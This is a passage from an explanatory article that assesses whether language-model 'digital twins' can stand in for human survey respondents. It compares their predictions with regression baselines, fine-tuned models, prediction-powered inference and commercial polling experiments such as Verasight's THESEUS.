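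| De-meaned R² | The 19 new studies | Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the full record | 4.44% | 5.28% |
| Ridge regression on the same records | 9.00% | 15.35% |
| Retest ceiling | 61.2% (assumed) | 61.2% |

The records therefore contain at least two to three times as much information about individual deviations as the twins' answers captured. They may contain more, because a linear regression misses predictors that matter only in combination. Still, both methods missed about 46 of the 61 points of stable variation in Twin-2K-500, so much of what makes people's answers differ may not be in the records.

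Unlike the language model, though, the regression was fitted to other people's answers to the target item. Those answers could show that people with a certain personality score tend to distrust hiring algorithms, whereas the language model had to infer such links from general knowledge. So the language model may have identified the relevant facts in the record without being able to infer what they implied.

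The value of other people's answers depends on how many there are. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), a statistical model predicted how people rated their own health. Its predictions correlated with their answers at about 0.33 after training on 100 people, 0.46 after 1,000 and 0.49 after 5,000. GPT-5-mini reached 0.443 without any training answers, which the statistical model would have needed almost 1,000 to match. In the new studies, the ridge regression had about 650 training answers per item on average. On the health question, a statistical model with that many answers would have done only about as well as GPT-5-mini, so having training data did not guarantee the regression's clear lead over the twins. But health is a favourable case for a language model, because health's links to age and income are well known.

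*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) gave statistical models and four language models the same detailed information about respondents. The statistical models, trained on observed outcomes, had lower errors and higher correlations.

### Why policy questions went better

A lack of information could explain why the twins recovered 13.4 points of the person-by-item signal on people's own policy views but only 0.4 points on the 29 items unrelated to policy. The records include party and ideology, which are closely related to policy views. Most of the 29 items come from experiments in which participants saw different versions of a question, and a personality test may help little in predicting how someone responds to those. The twins also did poorly at predicting people's guesses about public support for the same policies, so a political topic alone was not enough for accurate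 prediction.

But the contrast would look the same if the model failed to use the records. Many texts describe what Republicans and Democrats think about taxes, while few describe which personality scores go with which errors of judgement. A model could therefore interpret party correctly and overlook equally useful facts in the same record. Running the ridge regression separately on the 29 items would help to distinguish these explanations, because if it also failed, the information would probably be missing from the records.

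Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) ran a similar test in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*. For questions about cognitive biases, they trained small decision trees on the answers of 20 people and tested them on 30 others. With 28 relevant answers from each person's record, the trees reached 74.5% accuracy, while predicting the average of the 20 training answers reached 74.9%. This suggests that the records contain little that helps predict answers to such questions, but with only 20 training examples a tree can find only strong relationships.

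Which information helps also depends on the topic. In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025), nine small open models predicted whether users of a debating website would agree with a statement. The score below averages the F1 for "agree" and "disagree", so a model that always gives the same answer scores poorly.

| Information about the user | Average score |
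|---|---|
| None | 50.5 |
| Demographics | 56.0 |
| Earlier stances, about 16 per user | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

Demographics helped most with politics and religion, where earlier stances added little. For sports and entertainment, earlier stances helped most and demographics added little. In some categories, such as music, the models did worse with demographics than with no information. A predictor that weighed evidence correctly could ignore unhelpful facts, so extra information would not lower its accuracy on average. Many of the differences between conditions are small enough to be chance, but any real drop in accuracy means the models misused the information.

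### Selecting the record for the task

If a model overlooks relevant facts in a long record, giving it only those facts should help. Simply shortening the record has produced mixed results. Ye and colleagues point out that summaries of Park and colleagues' interviews predicted almost as well as the transcripts, while a summary of the Twin-2K-500 records did worse than the full records.

Deng and colleagues therefore selected the content for a specific task, predicting whether someone would buy a product at a given price. A language model read the purchase questions, proposed six traits that might matter and looked for evidence of them in people's other answers. The researchers kept the two traits that improved predictions for 20 people and 20 products, which were restraint in spending and a preference for distinctive brands. The final prompt contained only the seven answers used as evidence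 of these traits, plus a rule for when each trait should affect the prediction.

The test of the method used 30 other people and 20 other products. The participants had answered the purchase questions twice. With the selected answers, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 62.3% against their first responses and from 55.8% to 62.6% against their second. Since the new prompt added no facts about anyone, the model must have been using the full record poorly.

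This does not show that the selected answers helped the model tell people apart, because the new prompt could also have improved its idea of how people in general respond to prices and brands. Deng and colleagues trained decision trees on the same 20 people and products, using product features and either the seven answers or two trait scores calculated from them. They then gave the trees other people's data, in a test similar to the reassignment test described earlier. The table shows accuracy on the second occasion.

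| Predictor | With the person's own data | With someone else's data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, full record | 55.8% | not reported |
| GPT-5.4-nano, selected answers and rule | 62.6% | not reported |
| Decision tree, seven answers | 65.8% | 65.8% |
| Decision tree, two trait scores | 68.5% | 65.2% |

Even with the wrong person's data, the trees did better than the language model with the right person's. Most of their advantage therefore came from learning which products people tend to buy. The trait scores did contain some information about individuals, which improved the tree's result by 3.3 points. Without a reassignment test of the language model, it is unclear how much of its gain came from information about individuals. People gave the same answer on both occasions 85.0% of the time, and every method was still far below that level.

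### Are the twins too close to the base model?

Peng and colleagues think the twins are too close to the base model and propose the human standard deviation as a benchmark for progress. A short calculation shows whether moving the twins' standard deviation towards it would improve individual predictions.

Let the human deviations have a standard deviation of 1. The predicted deviations have a standard deviation of s, which is the spread ratio, and a correlation of r with the human ones. If the model's averages are correct, the expected squared error is

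1 + s² − 2rs

Predicting the item mean gives s = 0, so the error is 1. The error is smallest when s = r, which is the rule derived earlier for well-calibrated predictions. At s = 2r, the predictions are no better than the item mean, and at larger values of s they are worse.

In the new studies, r was about 0.21 and the median spread ratio was 0.63.

| Predictions | Spread ratio | Squared error relative to the item mean |
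|---|---|---|
| Item mean for everyone | 0 | 1.00 |
| Twins, with deviations cut to a third | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| Twins as they were | 0.63 | 1.13 |
| Twins, stretched to the human spread | 1.00 | 1.58 |

The twins' answers vary too much for the signal they carry, and stretching them to the human spread would make the predictions much worse.

These figures are only illustrative, because they again mix a pooled correlation with a median spread ratio. Errors in the twins' averages also lower the pooled correlation somewhat. Removing those errors raises it to about 0.24 and lowers the squared error from 1.13 to 1.10. Leaving them in would add roughly 0.12 to the squared error, based on the typical difference that Peng and colleagues report. The measured absolute error is also higher for the twins than for the item mean, but the gap is smaller, at 24.2 points versus 23.1.

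The excess spread also appears outside the new studies. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the median spread ratio was more than twice the correlation. GPT-3's answers to the election survey had almost the same spread as the human answers, with a ratio of 0.99, but the correlation was only 0.33.

A better twin would have both a higher correlation and a wider spread, as a defender of Peng and colleagues' view could point out, but the twins' spread is already wider than a much better twin would need. If the twins had extracted as much from the records as the ridge regression did, their correlation would have been 0.30, and the right spread ratio would also have been 0.30. Their ratio of 0.63 would suit a correlation of 0.63, three times the actual one. The human spread is a sensible target for simulating a population's variety, but using it as a target for individual predictions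 rewards a model for adding noise.

### Newer models, temperature and reasoning

Peng and colleagues released predictions from 23 combinations of model, persona and settings. Ahn and colleagues calculated the de-meaned R² for each. The main results with the full record are below.

| Model and settings | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, default temperature | 3.05% |
| GPT-4.1, default temperature, with reasoning | 3.86% |
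| GPT-4.1, temperature 0 | 4.44% |
| GPT-4.1, temperature 0, with reasoning | 4.27% |
| DeepSeek, default temperature | 3.44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, default temperature | 3.14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, default temperature | 2.81% |
| GPT-5, default temperature | 2.19% |

Setting the temperature to 0 helped, while telling the model to reason before answering helped only at the default temperature. GPT-4.1 scored 3.05% at its default temperature, which is the right baseline for the other models. DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse.

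On the original Twin-2K-500 questions, scores ranged from 3.87% to 6.21% across models, temperatures and output formats. Reasoning lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score from 5.28% to 4.23%. No combination came close to the regression's 15.35%.

A larger model helped somewhat with the purchase questions. When Deng and colleagues gave the full record to GPT-5.4 instead of the smaller GPT-5.4-nano, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on the first occasion, a gain that could be due to chance, and by 5.1 points on the second. The larger model with the full record was about as accurate as the smaller one with seven selected answers.

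### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen examples, in this case people's survey answers. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reproduce the participants' earlier answers, then had it predict their answers in the new studies. Toubia and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on answers from 500 people in Twin-2K-500. Ahn and colleagues compared both models with the versions that had not been fine-tuned.

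| | GPT-4.1, new studies | GPT-4.1-mini, Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread ratio | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.58 → 0.72 |
| Person-by-item signal recovered, in points | 4.31 → 1.71 | 5.67 → 0.52 |
| Correlation between model and human item means | 0.77 → 0.59 | 0.70 → 0.29 |
| Average error in item means, out of 100 | 8.6 → 20.3 | 11.5 → 11.8 |

Training greatly improved GPT-4.1 on the benchmark of matching the human spread, but it removed most of the information about how individuals differ on particular questions. The model's squared error, calculated with the formula above, rose from 1.13 to about 1.58 times that of the item mean, even before counting the errors in its averages.

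Fine-tuning may still work despite these two failures. Peng and colleagues found that their trained model followed instructions less well, which may have made its answers worse for reasons unrelated to individuality. Raising its temperature to 0.7 cut the average error in its item means from 20.3 to about 10 points but also lowered its de-meaned R² from 2.31% to 1.61%.

Kolluri and colleagues (2025) trained a set of models called Socrates on 2.9 million answers to social science experiments. According to a summary by Kinzinger and Hartmann, the version based on Qwen2.5-14B matched the distribution of human answers 13.2% better than GPT-4o on studies that were not in its training data. Ahn and colleagues tested whether Socrates could also tell people apart, using one version trained to reproduce people's answers and another trained to prefer the real answer over a rejected one.

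| De-meaned R² | 170 studies used in training | 40 other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates, trained to reproduce answers | 7.57% | 0.73% |
| Socrates, trained to prefer real answers | 3.65% | 1.83% |
| GPT-4o-mini, without this training | 1.50% | 1.77% |

Socrates predicted individuals' answers much better than GPT-4o-mini on the studies used in its training, but no better on other studies. For the training studies, it had learned from people's answers to the same questions, as a regression does, and it may have memorized some of the answers it was tested on. Training did not help it predict how individuals would differ on new questions, although its predictions of the distribution of answers did improve.

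Wang and colleagues, who tested twins on behavioural experiments, cite more encouraging results from training models on people's observed behaviour. Such training has improved predictions of people's later actions, and Centaur has predicted the choices of new participants and choices in new experiments better than earlier models did. Centaur learned from more than 10 million choices by 60,000 people, recorded trial by trial. Some of its success may come from having a person's earlier choices in the same experiment, which are much closer to the choice being predicted than a personality test is. When Peng and colleagues gave Centaur a summary of each person's record, its de-meaned R² in the new studies was 0.20%, compared with 0.18% for an ordinary Llama model. They suggest that the older Llama model underlying Centaur, or the unfamiliar format of the questions, may have lowered its score.

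### Correcting the answers afterwards

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and correct its answers with a second program trained on human data. The simplest correction would be to shrink the twins' deviations to a third of their size. This requires a sample of human answers to estimate the right factor, and it can't improve the ranking of people on any single item.

Asking for a probability instead of a definite answer may reduce the excess spread at the source. In *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026), GPT-5.4 twins predicted yes-or-no outcomes from Twin-2K-500, and predictions read from the token probabilities worked better than the yes-or-no answers. When yes is only slightly more likely than no, a prediction of 55% preserves that uncertainty, whereas "yes" counts as 100%.

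Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, trained a more elaborate correction. Eight language models each answered a question once for the same person's demographic profile. A neural network then learned to predict that person's real answer from the eight answers, the question and the profile. The training data included other people's answers to the same questions, so the network could also learn each question's average answer.

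| Predictor on Twin-2K-500 | Reduction in average error | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's answer, uncorrected | none | 0.285 |
| Network without any model answers | 19% | 0.155 |
| Network with one model's answer | 21% | 0.245 |
| Network with the average of eight answers | 23% | 0.294 |
| Network with all eight answers | 24% | 0.298 |

The full method reduced the error by 24%, but the network reduced it by 19% without seeing any language model's answers. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people usually respond. Adding the language models' answers nearly doubled the network's correlation across people, from 0.155 to 0.298, so those answers contained information that the network failed to extract from the profiles. But 0.298 was only slightly higher than the 0.285 that GPT-4o's uncorrected answers achieved.

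On a set of American opinion polls, the correlation rose much more, from 0.158 to 0.465, but the network without model answers already reached 0.390. The test also had only about five people per question, far too few for a stable correlation, and the results varied widely between training runs.

Jiang and Liu also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same data. The fine-tuned model's average error for individuals was slightly higher than that of uncorrected GPT-4o on Twin-2K-500 and 12% higher on the opinion polls. Because the two are different models, this comparison does not show whether the training improved Qwen3-8B.

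### Using the person's own answers

The most effective remedy is an earlier answer to the same question, which recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal in Twin-2K-500.

Repeating someone's earlier answer has a spread ratio of about 1 and a correlation of 0.612 with the later answer. Under the squared-error formula, its error is therefore 0.78 times that of predicting the item mean. Pulling the earlier answer towards the mean by the right amount lowers this to 0.63. The same rough calculation gives 1.07 for the twins in that dataset.

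If a person has never answered a question, the nearest substitute is their answers to closely related questions. *LLMs as survey respondents* tested this by having three language models fill in missing answers from the rest of a person's questionnaire, using two surveys about automated and light electric vehicles. The models' predictions became steadily worse as the share of known answers fell. In one survey, they ended up no better than copying the person's answer to the most similar question.

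A few new questions on the topic may therefore improve a twin more than a longer general record. To predict Anna's view on hiring algorithms, for example, a researcher could ask her whether she would trust a computer to approve a loan. But this requires going back to Anna, which simulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

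## Judging whether a model can stand in for survey respondents

Few surveys aim to find out what a particular person thinks. A ministry may want the country's average view on redistribution, a party may want to know how that view differs by age, and a charity may want to know which of two appeals raises more money. A simulation that gives the average instead of each person's answer can be adequate for one of these purposes and useless for another, so we have to judge separately for each use whether models can replace respondents.

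| What the survey is for | What the simulation has to get right | What happens if everyone gets the average answer |
|---|---|---|
| A population average | The item mean | Helpful, if it is the right average |
| A distribution of answers | The share of people choosing each option | Fatal |
| Differences between groups | Each group's mean | Fatal with the population average, helpful with accurate group averages |
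| Relations between variables | Which answers go together | Fatal |
| A treatment effect | How the average moves between conditions | Harmless for the size of the effect, fatal for its statistical significance |
| One person's answer | That person's deviation | Fatal, since the answer contains nothing about the person |

A model can reproduce a population's distribution of answers without knowing anything about individuals, but its answers have to vary. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) found that chatbots' survey answers were severely homogenized and suggest that the models favour the most common response.

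Group comparisons need accurate group averages, and with demographic profiles models can make the gaps between groups too wide or too narrow.

A model can misrepresent how variables are related even when it gets the group averages right. Suppose it gives every Democrat the Democratic average on two survey items and every Republican the Republican average. The two items will have a correlation of 1 or −1 across the simulated sample, even if they are barely related among real people.

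Small errors can also distort a relation if they differ between groups, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, explain. If predictions are 0.2 points too high for Republicans and 0.2 too low for Democrats, the errors cancel in the overall average but make the gap between the parties 0.4 points too wide. In a simple regression of the answers on a characteristic Z, the error in the slope is

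Cov(Z, prediction error) ÷ Var(Z)

Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. A regression on those labels was still biased by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

In an experiment, the treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so a model can predict it without predicting who will respond more strongly. Some of the models' best results have come from predicting these effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects in a set of American survey experiments that Ashokkumar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley. But simulated effects tend to be too large, and Hullman and colleagues report that models reproduced far fewer effects on sensitive topics such as race and gender (42%, down from 77%).

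Statistical significance means little in a simulation. In a collection of 156 psychology and management studies that Hullman and colleagues describe, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in the human studies. If both figures held for the same model, a significant simulated effect would be no evidence of a real one.

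Narrow answers are one cause, because significance tests compare the effect with the spread of answers within each condition. A spread ratio of 0.63 makes a standardized effect 1.6 times too large. Sample size is another cause, since a researcher can keep adding simulated participants until even a very small difference becomes significant.

### What the model's knowledge is worth in human respondents

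A model that can roughly predict the mean answer to a survey question before anyone runs the survey is useful. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, concede that results so far have been limited but argue that simulation can fulfil its promise if researchers solve five tractable problems. One way to measure how useful a model is today is to estimate how many human respondents would provide as much information.

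Peng and colleagues compared the twins' typical error in an average answer, 0.352 human standard deviations, to the error from a sample of about ten people. The equivalent sample is closer to five people. The 0.352 is an average absolute error, and a sample mean's average absolute error is about 0.80σ/√n, which equals 0.352σ when n is about 5. Even if 0.352σ were a root-mean-square error, the equivalent sample would be about eight people, since the expected squared error of a sample mean, σ²/n, equals (0.352σ)² when n is about 8.

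Five to ten people per question is a very small sample for a national survey, but it could be useful to someone with 1,000 draft questions and no budget. The twins' item means correlated at 0.77 with the human ones, so the twins could help weed out questions on which nearly everyone would give the same extreme answer. They would probably be less help in choosing among ten versions of a slogan, since that correlation was measured across questions on very different topics.

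The model's estimate can also supplement a human sample. Suppose the estimate is as accurate as a sample of eight people, and its errors are independent of the human sample's and average out to zero across questions. Adding it to a sample of 20 is then equivalent to surveying 28 people, a gain of 40%. For a sample of 1,000, the gain is 0.8%. The model therefore helps most when there are few respondents, which is also when it is hardest to check whether its errors on the new question are as small as they were in the test.

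*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures the value of a language model's predictions about individuals by their "equivalent sample size". This is the number of people whose data a statistical method needs to predict as well as the model.

One study used the 2021 wave of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American household survey. GPT-4 received a persona with details such as age, occupation, education and health, and predicted the person's hourly wage or whether the person owned a home, drank or smoked. The survey data came out in October 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended in April 2023, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers.

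Gao and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a random forest and a regression that keeps only the most useful predictors. To find a method's error with 50 training examples, they divided the respondents into blocks of 50, trained the method on one block and tested it on everyone else. They repeated this for every block and averaged the errors. Doing the same for other block sizes gives a curve of error that falls as the training data grow. The equivalent sample size is the number of training examples at which the curve reaches GPT-4's error.

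| Outcome | GPT-4's error | People needed by the regression | People needed by the random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $12.50 (root mean squared error) | at least 20 | at least 17 |
| Homeownership | 24% wrong | at least 676 | at least 590 |
| Drinking | 40% wrong | at least 59 | at least 41 |
| Smoking | 23% wrong | at least 1 | at least 1 |

The numbers of people are lower bounds at 95% confidence, so the true values could be higher.

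GPT-4 was wrong about equally often on smoking and homeownership, yet its knowledge was worth data from about 600 people on homeownership and possibly nothing on smoking. This is probably because the two differ in how common they are. A method trained on a single person can only repeat that person's answer for everyone. If 13% of people smoke, it will be wrong 2 × 0.13 × 0.87 = 23% of the time on average, while always answering "doesn't smoke" would be wrong only 13% of the time.

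The 600 means that GPT-4 had roughly as much information about how age, marriage, income and other characteristics relate to home ownership as a statistical method gets from data on 600 people. It does not mean that GPT-4 could replace a survey of 600 people. A model can capture these relationships well but estimate the share of Americans who own a home poorly, or the reverse.

### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

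A researcher with some human answers can use them to correct a simulation. In prediction-powered inference, a model predicts the answers of a small group of people who took the survey and a much larger group who did not. The estimate of the mean is

λ × (average prediction in the large group) + average of (answer − λ × prediction) in the small group

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the predictions get. When λ is 0, the estimate is the average of the human answers.

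Suppose the true mean of the income item is 2.5, but the 100 people who answer it happen to average 2.60. The model's predictions average 2.10 for these 100 people and 2.04 for 10,000 others. With λ at 1, the estimate is 2.04 + (2.60 − 2.10) = 2.54. The model's predictions are about half a point too low for both groups, so that error cancels. They are also 0.06 higher for the 100 people than for the others, which suggests that the 100 tend to answer slightly higher, so the estimate is 0.06 below their average of 2.60.

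If the model predicts 2.5, the exact true mean, for everyone, the estimate is 2.5 + (2.60 − 2.5) = 2.60, the same as without the model. The method cancels out the model's average, which protects the estimate from errors in that average but also means that getting it exactly right doesn't help. The model can reduce the number of human answers a survey needs only if its predictions differ between people in the right way.

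How much they save depends on the correlation ρ between predictions and answers across people. With the best λ and a very large second group, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.2, typical of the twins in the new studies, would let a researcher survey 960 people instead of 1,000. With the German twins' correlations of 0.50 to 0.59, the researcher would need a quarter to a third fewer answers, provided long records were already available for many more people than the survey had to reach. Even a twin that captured every stable difference between people in Twin-2K-500 would reduce the number of answers needed by only about 61%.

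The best λ equals the correlation divided by the spread ratio, which is the calibration slope from earlier. For the twins in the new studies, it is about a third. Using their predictions at full weight would make the estimate's variance 13% higher than using the human answers alone.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* tested the method with 100 human answers to each of three American survey questions, about daily calorie intake, standard of living compared with one's parents', and the Supreme Court. The researchers generated answers with four models, using demographic prompts, written personas and two kinds of fine-tuning. The estimated means were off by an average of 35% to 86% without correction, depending on the approach, and by 3% to 5% with correction and a well-chosen λ.

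Most of that improvement came from the 100 people. The average λ was 0.15 for calories, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates stayed close to the plain human averages. Adding thousands of simulated answers improved precision as much as adding 1 to 7 more people would have on average, and 14 in the best case. With λ fixed at 1, the simulated answers made the estimates considerably less precise.

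In another test with 1,000 human answers on diet, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* found the lowest bias when 200 answers were used for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. Correcting the overall average does not guarantee that the error will fall for every group. It fell in six of the seven groups tested but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

### Can twins make up for missing participants?

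Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 twins and tested whether twins could reduce the number of human participants without making the conclusions less reliable. They call this "statistical substitutability". It depends on what a model is used for, so the same twins could have it for one effect but not another.

Each study compared two conditions. A twin can reduce the number of participants a study needs only if it predicts who will answer higher or lower than others in the same condition. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the condition averages before correlating the twins' answers with people's. The table shows four of the studies, with effects in standard deviations.

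| Study | Effect in people | Effect in twins | Correlation within conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (the same choice in different words) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| Anchoring (a number that sways later estimates) | 0.93 | 0.12 | −0.008 |
| Sunk cost (past spending that sways a decision) | −0.62 | 0.91 | 0.000 |
| Proportion dominance (percentages that outweigh absolute numbers) | 0.22 | −0.04 | 0.260 |

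In the framing study, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well but gave almost no information about who departed from the average. In the proportion dominance study, they gave more information about individuals than in any of the other 11 studies, but their average effect had the wrong sign. Across all 12 studies, the median correlation was 0.028, and ten of the 12 correlations were smaller than 0.10. The twins' effects had the right direction in only seven studies.

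Wang and colleagues then imagined a study that had recruited 90% of its planned participants. To recover the missing precision, the twins' correlation has to satisfy

ρ² > 1 − 0.90

so ρ must be above 0.316. None of the 12 reached that level. In 500 random draws per study, at the studies' actual sizes, the twins never made up the missing 10%. In a much smaller design, with 114 of 128 planned participants, they succeeded in 17.8% of the draws for proportion dominance and in 3% or fewer for every other study. Some of those successes were probably luck, since a correlation estimated from 114 people can easily land above the threshold by chance.

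One objection is that a personality test and a spending history have little to do with framing or sunk costs. Wang and colleagues therefore added a study of how much American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility, for which the profiles included the most relevant fact, the person's party. GPT-5.4 had about half as much error in the average gaps as GPT-4.1-mini (23.3 points instead of 44.8), but its average correlation was only slightly higher (0.222 instead of 0.190). The largest gain in precision for any model was 6.9%. A newer model can therefore be much better at estimating averages but barely more useful as a replacement for participants.

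### What published validations check

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on simulated respondents, of which 52 used the simulated answers empirically. Of those 52, 35 tested nothing beyond means, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2026) also object that most evaluations compare distributions instead of individual predictions.

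These counts show how little published evidence there is for claims about anything other than means. The 35 papers may still be right, since a test of means is enough for a claim about means.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* that researchers should judge simulated data as they judge a representative sample, by whether its statistics match the population's. They think the field has focused too much on individuals and on whether behaviour looks plausible. Their benchmark compares data from 15 models with seven social surveys on five kinds of pattern, from the distribution of a single variable to the order of events in people's lives.

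That is a sensible standard for most social research. A dataset of invented people could meet it without matching any real person, as long as the right answers occurred together. But it is much harder to meet than matching averages, because the data have to reproduce relations between variables. For example, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's simulated employees produced statistically significant indirect effects (one variable affecting another through a third) that were not significant in the human data, according to a summary in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026).

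A model that matches people on old questions may still fail on new ones. Hullman and colleagues use the term "validate-then-simulate" for the usual practice, in which researchers show that a model matches people on some questions and then use it alone on others. This is safe only if the model did not see the relevant questions in training and its errors do not change the quantity being estimated. The second condition is very hard to confirm without human answers to the new questions, and having those answers would make the simulation unnecessary.

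Hullman and colleagues see more promise in simulating first and validating afterwards. A simulation can reveal a confusing instruction or help researchers choose among 20 designs, and the researchers then test the chosen design with people. If the simulation was wrong, they will have chosen a poor design, but they won't have added a false finding to the literature. For studies meant to confirm a hypothesis, Hullman and colleagues recommend corrections such as prediction-powered inference.

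### What companies and pollsters have tried

Investors are putting large sums into simulated respondents. Peng and colleagues report that Simile, a start-up that grew out of Park and colleagues' interview study, raised $100 million, and that other companies in the field have valuations of around $1 billion.

Some of these companies also publish validation methods. Chidichimo and colleagues, who work at one of them, Artificial Societies, present a benchmark that matches 11 tests to clients' possible uses. They chose not to set a single pass mark. They report that models often answer too consistently, use too little of the scale and distort the relations between personality traits. Richer profiles improved some models' predictions and worsened others'.

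Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) published *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* in June, just after the polling organization Gallup announced that it was researching the technology. Verasight, which published the study, sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in finding that digital twins can't replace them. The US National Academies host slides from a talk that lists reasons for scepticism, including flattened identities and sensitivity to wording, but these are the speaker's views, not official guidance.

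Verasight ran four experiments. In the first, GPT-4o-mini answered for 1,500 respondents using their demographics and party. Its estimate of President Trump's approval rating was off by about four points, but it classified about 20% of the real disapprovers as approvers and misidentified the most popular answer to a question about housing rules. A second experiment added voting records, another attitude and a newer model, with mixed results. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* used questions submitted by pollsters and market researchers, and the simulated answers failed on both political and non-political topics. Morris and colleagues reported an average error of 14.5 percentage points across the 52 questions in their third experiment.

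In the fourth experiment, they tried to build the best simulated poll they could, which they named THESEUS. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census data and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, news habits and view of their finances. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for every answer to 16 questions.

We can convert the errors into the size of a poll that would be equally accurate. A simple random sample of n people misses a share near 50% by about 40/√n points on average, and smaller shares by less, so the poll sizes in the last column are rough upper limits.

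| Question | Average error in points | Equivalent poll, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 | 490 people |
| Trump's approval | 2.1 | 360 people |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 | 21 people |
| Awareness of the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 | 10 people |
| Average of all 16 questions | 6.6 | 37 people |

Simulating 5,000 people instead of 500 lowered the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, because a larger sample cannot remove errors that the simulated people share. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse. The model inferred how the nation as a whole would answer and shifted everyone's answers towards that, replacing individual opinions with the population prior.

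The errors were larger within parties, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. THESEUS made the parties too similar, whereas the models that Bang and colleagues tested made them too different. THESEUS may have done so because Verasight used separate statistical models to supply each person's party, ideology and past vote. Some profiles may therefore have combined a Republican affiliation with a Democratic vote, and the answers for such a person would fall between those of the two parties.

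### A checklist for claims of substitution

Morris and colleagues conclude that simulation is "genuinely competitive with traditional surveys" for approval and the vote for Congress. Seven questions help to judge a claim like this.

1. **What would the simulation replace?** Here it is the national percentages on two questions. The errors within parties rule out using it for party breakdowns.

2. **Did the test measure that quantity?** Yes. Morris and colleagues compared national percentages with national percentages, and also worked out how far a real poll of 1,000 people would typically miss.

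3. **How well would a simple baseline have done?** They don't report one. The previous month's poll would be an obvious choice, and so would a regression on the 15,000 interviews. Party, ideology and past vote explain over 95% of the variance in answers to both questions, so a regression might do as well without a language model.

4. **Were the questions new to the model?** No. Pollsters have published thousands of results on Trump's approval. The largest error was on awareness of a military strike that took place after the model's training.

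5. **How many human answers did the simulation use?** It used about 15,000 interviews, which Morris and colleagues price at $65,000 to $70,000. At the same price per interview, a new poll of 1,000 people would cost about $4,500. The correct answers also came from this pool of interviews, and the researchers weighted the simulated people to match its political make-up, which makes the test easier than predicting an independent poll.

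6. **Could a user have known in advance where it would work?** Only partly. Morris and colleagues suggest that simulation works when party loyalty largely determines the answer. That is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the results for the same 16 questions.

7. **Who gains if the claim is true?** Verasight's competitors do, which makes its two favourable results more believable. Its unfavourable results deserve a repeat by someone who doesn't sell surveys.

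The claim holds for forecasts of two numbers that many other polls already track. But in its next most accurate forecast, on a question about immigration by skilled workers, THESEUS missed by 4.1 points, making it no more accurate than a poll of 95 people.
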